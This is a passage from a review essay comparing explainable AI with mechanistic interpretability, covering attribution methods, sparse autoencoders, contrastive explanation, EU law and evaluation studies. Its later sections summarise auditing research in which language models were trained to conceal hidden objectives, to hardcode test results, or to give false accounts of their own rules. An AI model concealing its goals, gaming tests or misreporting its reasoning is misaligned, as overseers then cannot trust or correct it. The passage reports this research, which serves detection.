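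| **Attribution to components** | Conductance (2018), concept relevance propagation (2022) | Scores pass back from the output to internal features | Comparison with a second prompt, and checks by patching |

Activation patching is the clearest case of an existing method under a new name. A popular guide by Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Jesse Vig and colleagues and Atticus Geiger and colleagues had each applied it to neural networks in 2020.

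Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They replaced "nurse" with "man", recorded the activations, and inserted the activation of a neuron or attention head into the run on the original prompt. Let y be the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The component's *indirect effect* is

y(original prompt, component patched) / y(original prompt) − 1.

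If patching one head raises y from 0.25 to 0.5, the head's indirect effect is 1. The logarithm of y is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", so the same patch raises the logit difference by ln 2, or about 0.69. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used the same measure, on a different scale, to study how GPT-2 small predicts a name.

Geiger and colleagues used the same operation to test whether a network based on BERT follows a proposed algorithm for judging implication. "Holding a tree" implies "holding a plant", but "not holding a plant" implies "not holding a tree". The algorithm first works out how the two words are related, then reverses the answer if there is a negation. The researchers swapped the relevant activations between examples and checked whether the network's answers changed as they would if it followed the algorithm. Later researchers added path patching, which Wang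 and colleagues used to show how one group of attention heads affects another.

With steering, the addition is more substantial. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped photographs from those on random ones. Let v be the direction that points towards the striped ones. For a photograph with activation a and a "zebra" score f, the sensitivity to stripes is

S = v · ∂f/∂a.

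The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Steering adds αv to the activation a and runs the rest of the network. For small α, this changes the output by about αS, so TCAV uses a linear approximation to the effect of steering, just as attribution patching uses one for activation patching.

TCAV therefore shares the flat-slope problem, so it can show no sensitivity to a concept even when a large steering step would change the output. Steering also had a precedent in NLP, where Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022.

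Sparse autoencoders apply older mathematics to new data. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild patches of natural photographs from a few entries. They minimised a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entries' strengths, as a standard sparse autoencoder does. In 2018, NLP researchers trained sparse autoencoders on word vectors to make their dimensions easier to interpret.

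Matrix factorisation also approximates each activation vector as h ≈ Dz, usually with no negative entries in D or z. In image classifiers it typically extracts a few dozen concepts for one class, fewer than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder can have many more latents than neurons, which is necessary if the layer stores features in superposition.

The older methods also included controls that later work sometimes left out. TCAV compared its concept directions with directions learned from random sets of photographs. Network Dissection counted how many neurons matched a labelled concept, then showed that fewer matched after a random rotation of the layer. By 2018, NLP researchers had reported that probes could do well on random networks, and in 2025 Heap and colleagues made a similar point about automated scores for sparse autoencoders. Ignoring the earlier literature was therefore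 bad for the science as well as unfair to the people who wrote it.

### What was new

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach novel within computer vision but a continuation of existing work in NLP. Olah later recalled that a senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability research because of saliency maps, the dominant method at the time. Olah wanted such sceptics to take a second look, so a new name made sense. Network Dissection and TCAV had already examined internal features, so the main advance in vision was tracing how weights combine features into later ones.

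In language models too, mechanistic interpretability's best claim to novelty is explaining how parts combine. NLP researchers had described what single attention heads do, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Barez and colleagues see an older parallel in studies from the 1990s that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. An automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them, can describe the steps a network goes through, but a circuit also identifies the components that carry out each step.

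Scale also changed what researchers could look for. TCAV and supervised probes test only concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of candidate features from large language models without listing concepts in advance, and some of those features may be properties that nobody would have thought to test.

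### Did explainable AI ignore the inside of the network?

The opposite criticism is that explainable AI mostly ignored how networks work. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), compare it to psychology in a period when psychologists studied only observable behaviour. They write that interpretability research relied mainly on black-box techniques and that even attribution methods neglect a model's internal architecture.

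LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score input features, but other explainable AI methods examine the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus visualised internal feature maps in 2013, and TCAV, conductance and Neuron Shapley all score something inside the network. A 2022 survey co-written by Casper covered methods for interpreting the inner structure of networks. Only one of its 21 subsections on methods was about circuits, and only four relied largely on work from the AI safety community.

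Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explainable AI divides the problem into pieces and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to make it safe. This criticism fits a collection of separate heat maps and neuron labels well. But most circuit studies also explain one narrow task at a time, so mechanistic interpretability has yet to provide the understanding of whole systems that Kästner and Crook want from it.

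### One set of techniques, three things to score

Zhang and colleagues argue that the shared methods reflect a common problem. They compare three kinds of attribution, which score input features, training examples or internal components. All three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations, so they differ mainly in what they score:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
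|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove one part** | Occlusion | Retrain without one example | Ablation |
| **Shapley values** | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| **Gradients** | Gradient saliency | Influence functions, which estimate the effect of retraining | Attribution patching |
| **Fitted linear model** | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The comparison also helps predict where methods will fail. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a photograph, and the network can learn its label from either one. Retraining without one copy changes almost nothing, so both copies get a score near 0. Occlusion fails in the same way on min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), where it gives both inputs a score of 0. Data Shapley divides the credit between the copies.

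Zhang and colleagues use the gaps in their own, longer table to suggest new methods. For example, researchers have used second derivatives to score inputs and training examples, but not yet components. Zhang and colleagues also think the three kinds of attribution can complement each other. Component scores can help find neurons that encode a biased pattern, even though input scores might not reveal that the model relies on a sensitive attribute.

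They acknowledge the view that the three areas have benefited from developing separately. They also acknowledge that methods based on sparse autoencoders don't fit their categories, which matters because a sparse autoencoder produces new candidate parts to study instead of scoring existing ones. Their argument is persuasive about attribution, but it doesn't cover describing what a component does or how several components carry out an algorithm.

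*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups methods by how they fail, which also puts methods from both communities together. It classes probes, input attribution and sparse autoencoders as predictive methods, which suffer mainly from *underspecification*, where the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Ablation and circuit discovery are causal methods, and their main problem is *overdetermination*, where two or more causes are each enough to produce the behaviour.

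### Signs of convergence

Researchers from the two communities now often write together. Casper, Geiger, David Bau and Martin Wattenberg all co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Bau helped develop Network Dissection, and Wattenberg helped develop TCAV. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes once-scattered communities as converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

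Other researchers prefer the older name, explainable AI. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) lists both circuit-based methods and attribution as part of explainable AI for computer vision. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) treats mechanistic explanation as one strategy within explainable AI.

Putting mechanistic interpretability and explainable AI under one name doesn't solve the problems they share. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real work, and they apply this criticism to everything from input attribution to sparse autoencoders. Their coauthors include Rudin and two of the researchers behind the unified view of attribution. The team used a language model to survey papers from three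 major machine learning conferences. Srinivas reports in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that most of the papers proposed new methods and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions.

Some new methods combine both traditions. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on an existing network, names its latents automatically, and uses them as the concepts of a bottleneck model, so researchers don't have to choose the concepts in advance. The method also draws a saliency map for each concept, using nearly the same formula as Grad-CAM but with weights from the autoencoder instead of averaged gradients.

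## Who is each kind of explanation for, and what do they need from it?

An accurate explanation can still fail to answer its reader's question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He argued that researchers in explainable AI had mostly ignored this work and relied on their own sense of what makes an explanation good. He added that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

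### Why this and not that

Miller's central finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. "Because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

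A foil makes the explainer's job easier. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle" (the foil), it's enough to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Without a foil, the explainer would have to list every feature that makes the animal a spider. The foil also shows which part of the model the person doesn't understand. But people often don't state the foil, so the explainer has to ask or guess.

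Explanations are also *selective*, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and *social*, because they choose those causes to suit what the listener already knows. Miller therefore distinguishes explaining a decision from extracting and displaying a chain of causes. A specialist may be able to build an explanation from such a chain, but Miller doubts that a lay user could interpret the chain, however it was presented.

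Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil, especially when people are curious about how a fact fits into the world. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast, so philosophers don't need a special theory of it. Neither objection undermines the practical advice to find out which alternative a person had in mind.

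### One refused loan, four answers

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the small network f = min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 is annual income in units of €100,000 and x2 is savings in units of €50,000. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.8. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and savings of €10,000 scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could tell the applicant, "You scored 0.6 and needed 0.8. With €10,000 more in savings, or €20,000 more in income, we would have approved the loan." This explains both why the loan was refused rather than approved and what would have changed the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that these two kinds of explanation differ when there are many possible outcomes, but that the distinction is less clear when there are only two.

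The applicant may instead want to know why a neighbour got a loan when they did not, or why the bank approved the same application last year. If the bank has since raised its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8, that change answers the second question. No explanation of the network would include it, because the bank applies the cut-off to the network's output.

Advice about what to change also depends on cause and effect in the world, and Karimi cites work that builds this into the advice so that people can act on it. Ignoring tax, an applicant who gets a €7,000 raise and saves all of it for a year gains 0.07 from income and 0.14 from savings, which is enough for approval. The goal looks further away in the bank's letter because the letter changes only one input at a time.

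The bank's validator, who checks models before the bank uses them, needs to know how the score behaves for every kind of customer. The answer might be: "The score rises with the sum of the two inputs up to 1 and then stays flat. A euro of savings counts twice as much as a euro of annual income. We have few test cases for customers with debts." A validator who knew the mechanism would see that these customers are worth testing, because networks A and B from earlier differ when the sum is negative. For someone with an income of €10,000 and debts of €15,000, which count as negative savings, A gives −0.2 and B gives 0. Both scores lead to a refusal, but the difference could matter if the bank also used the score for another purpose.

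A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats people lawfully and whether its letters are true. The answer should include the approval and error rates for different groups, the history of the cut-off, and a sample of letters checked by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The network may not contain every answer. Karimi classes "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the data and the world that produced them. If men in the bank's data have higher incomes, a correct circuit for this network would show only that it adds income and savings.

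A researcher gets a description of the circuit: "One hidden neuron computes the shortfall, 1 − x1 − x2, which is 0.4 here, and the output layer subtracts it from 1. Setting the neuron to 0 raises the score to 1." This gives the researcher a mechanism and a way to test it. The validator might use it to choose further tests, and the regulator might want it if experts disagreed about how the model works. The applicant would gain nothing from it, because the letter would be the same for networks A and B.

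In a large model, the circuit would also be too big for the applicant to follow. Karimi accepts that researchers can trace a network's exact computation, but says people cannot understand billions of low-level parts unless someone groups them into larger variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic interpretability explains models rather than the whole systems people deal with. In this example, the system includes the cut-off, the bank's records and any employee who can overrule the score.

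### What European law gives the applicant

European law already entitles people to some explanations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for meaningful information about the "logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer couldn't afford it.

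The court ruled that the customer had a right to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank's letter to the applicant does this. A full circuit, like the formula, would probably not be concise and intelligible enough.

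The court also ruled that if a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority can therefore receive technical detail that would be of little use to the customer.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people who rely on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

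Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. Because Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, an applicant probably could not rely on it before then, but the GDPR right is already in force.

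### Contrast and selection inside a circuit

Mechanistic explanations are contrastive and selective too, although their readers are usually researchers. In the GPT-2 name study, the score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so "John" was the foil, Miller's term for an alternative outcome. The corrupted prompt used in activation patching is an alternative cause, which Miller calls a "counterfactual".

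Saliency maps can use a foil in the same way. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, considered the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying". Their contrastive version scores each token by

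xᵢ · ∇(q_target − q_foil),

where xᵢ is the vector that represents the token, q_target is the model's output for the word it chose, q_foil is its output for the alternative, and ∇ takes the slope with respect to xᵢ.

Slopes can be subtracted, so the contrastive map is the map for "barking" minus the map for "crying". Suppose "from" contributes 3 to both words, while "dog" contributes 2 to "barking" and 0.5 to "crying". The ordinary map for "barking" scores "from" at 3 and "dog" at 2, so "from" ranks highest. The contrastive map scores "from" at 0 and "dog" at 1.5. When the foil is "walking" instead, Yin and Neubig's map highlights "stop", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

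Yin and Neubig checked these maps with pairs of sentences in which one known word settles the grammar. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". Across 12 types of sentence, the contrastive maps generally agreed better with the known evidence than ordinary maps did, and the ordinary maps didn't always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This test assumes that the model uses the word a grammarian would point to, so it partly measures plausibility.

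Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure, which removes one token at a time, they were right 63.1% of the time, and 64.6% with the contrastive version. Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better, but the gains are under two percentage points. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy stayed between 47% and 53% under every condition, close to chance. The students' opinions changed much more than their accuracy, as they called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

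Mechanistic interpretability researchers prune an attribution graph by dropping the nodes with little influence on the output. A person explaining a decision instead leaves out causes that the listener already knows or can't change, even if their influence is large. In the loan example, income contributes twice as much to the score as savings do, but an applicant on a fixed salary needs to hear about savings.

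### How far the audience decides

Some philosophers conclude that whether an explanation is good depends on its audience. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) builds on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels of understanding an information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. A shopper needs to know that it adds up prices, while a repairer needs to know which part is broken. Zednik argues that the levels can distinguish what different people need to know about an AI system.

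In Nyrup and Robinson's *explanatory pragmatism*, explanation also depends on audience and purpose. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) describes a revised version that treats explanation as an activity with a goal in a particular situation. On this view, the bank's four answers are all proper explanations, and none is a simplified copy of another.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, apply a similar idea to medicine. They cite Zednik's observation that many post-hoc explanations are most useful to engineers, who can use them to catch gross errors. Theunissen and Browning propose *institutional explanations* for doctors, who have to decide whether to rely on a system in their own practice. These explanations set out why the system is reliable, suited to its task and properly adjusted to the setting. They could describe trials and monitoring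 without mentioning pixels or neurons.

Kästner and Crook argue that some aims require an explanation of the model's internal mechanism. Their example is CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. They say that ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have predicted this, and that a heat map over the label wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be dangerous.

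They also cite Article 14 of the AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations. Article 14 supports their case less than they suggest, because someone can often learn a system's limits by testing it, as a driver can learn a car's stopping distance without studying its brakes. Their argument is stronger for systems with too many possible inputs to test. They accept that studying the mechanism takes a lot of resources and may be justified only when the stakes are high.

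*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) helps reconcile these positions by separating explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who have to combine many experiments and refine their hypotheses over time. Kästner and Crook are mainly concerned with explanations for theorists, but they add that lay people's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone understands it deeply. A circuit could therefore benefit the loan applicant indirectly, by helping a validator find a fault before the bank uses the model.

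Ayonrinde and Jaburi want mechanistic explanations to describe real parts of the network, but they also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Even a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder to find features has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions. The two claims are compatible because the audience determines which question to answer and how precisely, but the answer must still be true of the network. If a bank reassures an applicant with a false account of its decision, it hasn't explained the decision, even if the account suits the applicant. Miller notes that organisations may be tempted to do this, because they may want an explanation to produce trust while the person asking for it wants to understand.

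### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

People don't always notice when an explanation is false. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. They highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores in five of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the rest. Participants had to say whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification.

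On average, respondents accepted 4.02 of the 5 real explanations, but also 2.59 of the 5 random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people invent a link between the words and the prediction once they have seen both. The survey was small, and it measured agreement with explanations, not the quality of anyone's decisions. A randomly chosen word can also sometimes support a classification by luck.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) describes a larger experiment on medical decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI model's predictions either alone or with heat maps showing which parts of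 the X-ray had influenced the model. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model, predictions only | down 11.3 points |
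| Biased model with heat maps | down 9.1 points |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from them. The difference of about two points between the last two rows was too small to distinguish from chance. The clinicians worked from written cases in an online survey, so the results may differ on a ward, where they could examine the patient. But the study tested explanations when they matter most, which is when the model is wrong and someone needs to notice.

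Experiments outside medicine have found a similar problem. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that only defends the AI's answer does little to help people decide when to reject it.

Contrastive explanations may work better for teaching people to make decisions themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tests explanations of how the AI's choice differs from the one a person is predicted to make. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations later made better decisions on their own than those who received ordinary one-sided explanations, and were no less accurate while using the AI. The result fits Miller's account of what people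 want from an explanation, but the experiment was about learning a task, so it doesn't show that contrast would help a clinician catch a biased model.

No participant in these experiments saw a circuit, an attribution graph or a list of latents. Researchers have hardly tested mechanistic explanations with lay users, so there is almost no evidence about whether they would help a loan applicant or a patient make better decisions. Miller's doubts about showing people chains of causes suggest that a raw circuit wouldn't help, but a short contrastive statement based on a circuit might. A fair test would compare that statement with one of the same length obtained by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. It would also need to include some false statements and wrong predictions, to test whether either kind of explanation helps people reject them.

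## What evidence is each held to, and which helps in practice?

An explanation can be correct but no more useful than changing the input and rerunning the model. Different kinds of evidence for an explanation establish different things. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, using network A from the earlier examples, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), as an illustration.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Example for network A | Who has usually offered it |
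|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausibility** | People find the explanation sensible | "Either input is enough" sounds right | Saliency maps, labels for latents |
| **Satisfied axioms** | The scores have stated properties on every network | 0.5 + 0.5 equals the rise in the output | Integrated gradients, SHAP |
| **Agreement with known ground truth** | The method works on cases like the test case | The account matches the formula we started from | Both traditions, mostly on artificial models |
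| **Effects of intervention** | A part matters, for the inputs and changes tested | At (0, 0), setting the hidden neuron to 0 raises the output to 1 | Mechanistic work; deletion tests do the same for inputs |
| **Prediction on new inputs** | The account holds beyond the cases behind it | The output at (−1, 0) is −1 | Neither very often |
| **Gain over a simple baseline** | The method is worth using for this task | None, if the user can simply run the network at (−1, 0) | Rare in both until recently |

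Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that definition, the last two rows matter most. The order isn't strict, though, because success at a task doesn't prove understanding. For example, a well-chosen prompt can change a model's behaviour without explaining anything.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

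LIME helped students notice the snow behind the huskies, but snow is easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if, when they added the cue to images it had assigned to other classes, it reassigned more than 85% of them to the cue's class. To count as sound, a classifier had to reassign fewer than 10% for every cue.

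They then measured how similar pairs of saliency maps were, where 1 means identical. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag as the cue:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound classifiers on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
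| Sound classifier on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a visible cue once the user has an image that contains it. The last row shows that they also highlight the tag when the classifier ignores it, so they raise false alarms. On untagged images, guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both classifiers. The other two methods give different maps, but with no tag in the image, the user can't tell from the difference what is wrong. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

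The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had no warning about possible cues, it was 3 with gradient maps, TCAV's concept scores or influential training examples. With a warning, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2. The explanations therefore made people more cautious, but seldom cautious enough to reject a faulty model.

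*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. It compares explanations from faulty and sound models, but a user with a single suspect model has no sound one to compare it with.

### Heat maps and radiologists

In *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions. Other radiologists had outlined the correct regions. One measure was overlap, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. If a map highlights 100 cells, the outline contains 40 and they share 30, the overlap is 30/110, or 27%. The other was the hit rate, the share of cases in which a map's highest-scoring point falls inside the outline. *MedicalPatchNet* also uses the hit rate.

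Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM's gap was largest on small regions and complex shapes. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but as with the husky on snow, a map can highlight something other than the target and still be faithful to the network.

Testing how much the network relies on the highlighted areas can rank the methods differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the areas of a chest X-ray that a map rated highest and measured how well the classifier still predicted. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below a random mask at 0.683, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. Yet the researchers thought Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused, and they advise caution with the measure. A random mask may do well because scattered pixels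 preserve a rough picture of the whole chest.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Samuel Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits (2024) gave the best early evidence that sparse autoencoders could help with a practical task. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession only 62% of the time.

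The researchers found the latents that the classifier relied on, judged which ones concerned gender and ablated them. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after they retrained the classifier without those latents. A classifier trained on balanced data also reached 93%. Ablating random latents made no difference. The method is useful when balanced data is unavailable, but a person still has to recognise which latents are irrelevant to the task.

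Later comparisons were less favourable to autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and to steer the models towards them. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they were fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89, compared with 0.17 for steering with autoencoder latents. For detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.94, and the latents scored 0.70. The latents may steer poorly partly because researchers label each one by what activates it, which can differ from what amplifying it does.

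Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder latents did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

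*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave the latents more opportunities to help by testing them on 113 datasets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The researchers chose the best probe for each dataset from a set of standard methods, then repeated the choice with autoencoder probes added to the set. The autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results overall. These results fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random autoencoders score well on several standard measures.

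All these comparisons count against using latents to detect or control a known concept, but they provide little evidence about how useful latents are for exploration.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

Auditing tests exploration more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that score answers during training, would score highly, even when this made its answers worse. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, with the help of sparse autoencoders and other techniques. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability helped them.

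In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such games repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. In each test, the agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

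With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and the most successful tool reached 58.0%. The five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered success by nearly four percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

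Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. In another case, the model cheated on coding tests by hardcoding the expected results. The latents pointed to competitive programming, which was relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool produces the right evidence but doesn't improve the investigation.

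### Gradients and circuits on the same task

Auditing benchmarks rarely include saliency methods. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) included them in *Pando*, for which they trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. A language model saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model applied that guess to 90 new inputs.

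The copies also differed in what they revealed about themselves. Some had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some received no training in explanation. The figures are the percentages of new decisions predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
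| Gradient attribution to fields | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP attribution to fields | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only the two attribution methods reliably helped when the model's own explanation was missing or false. In those two conditions, a program that searched for decision trees fitting the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 77.1% and 78.5%. The program had an advantage because it was given the fact that the rule was a tree, but its scores show that even RelP gained little over good use of the examples.

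Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools measured. RelP's scores depended mainly on whether the rule used a field, which accounted for 56% of their variation. The logit lens, which translates an intermediate activation into likely words, gave scores that depended mainly on which field was being tested. Whether the rule used that field explained only a further 2% of the variation. The researchers conclude that many tools show what the model represents rather than what it uses to decide.

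They also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. If I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, beyond the examples, the new input and the model's own explanation, then

best possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

with I in units called nats. If I is 0.005, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. If the model already gives a complete and truthful explanation, I is 0 and no tool can improve on it. A benchmark therefore has to control what the model reveals when asked, or it may credit a tool for information that a simple question would have produced.

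The task suits input attribution because it mostly involves finding the relevant fields. It doesn't show that gradients would be better than circuit tracing at explaining how a model combines those fields.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to read

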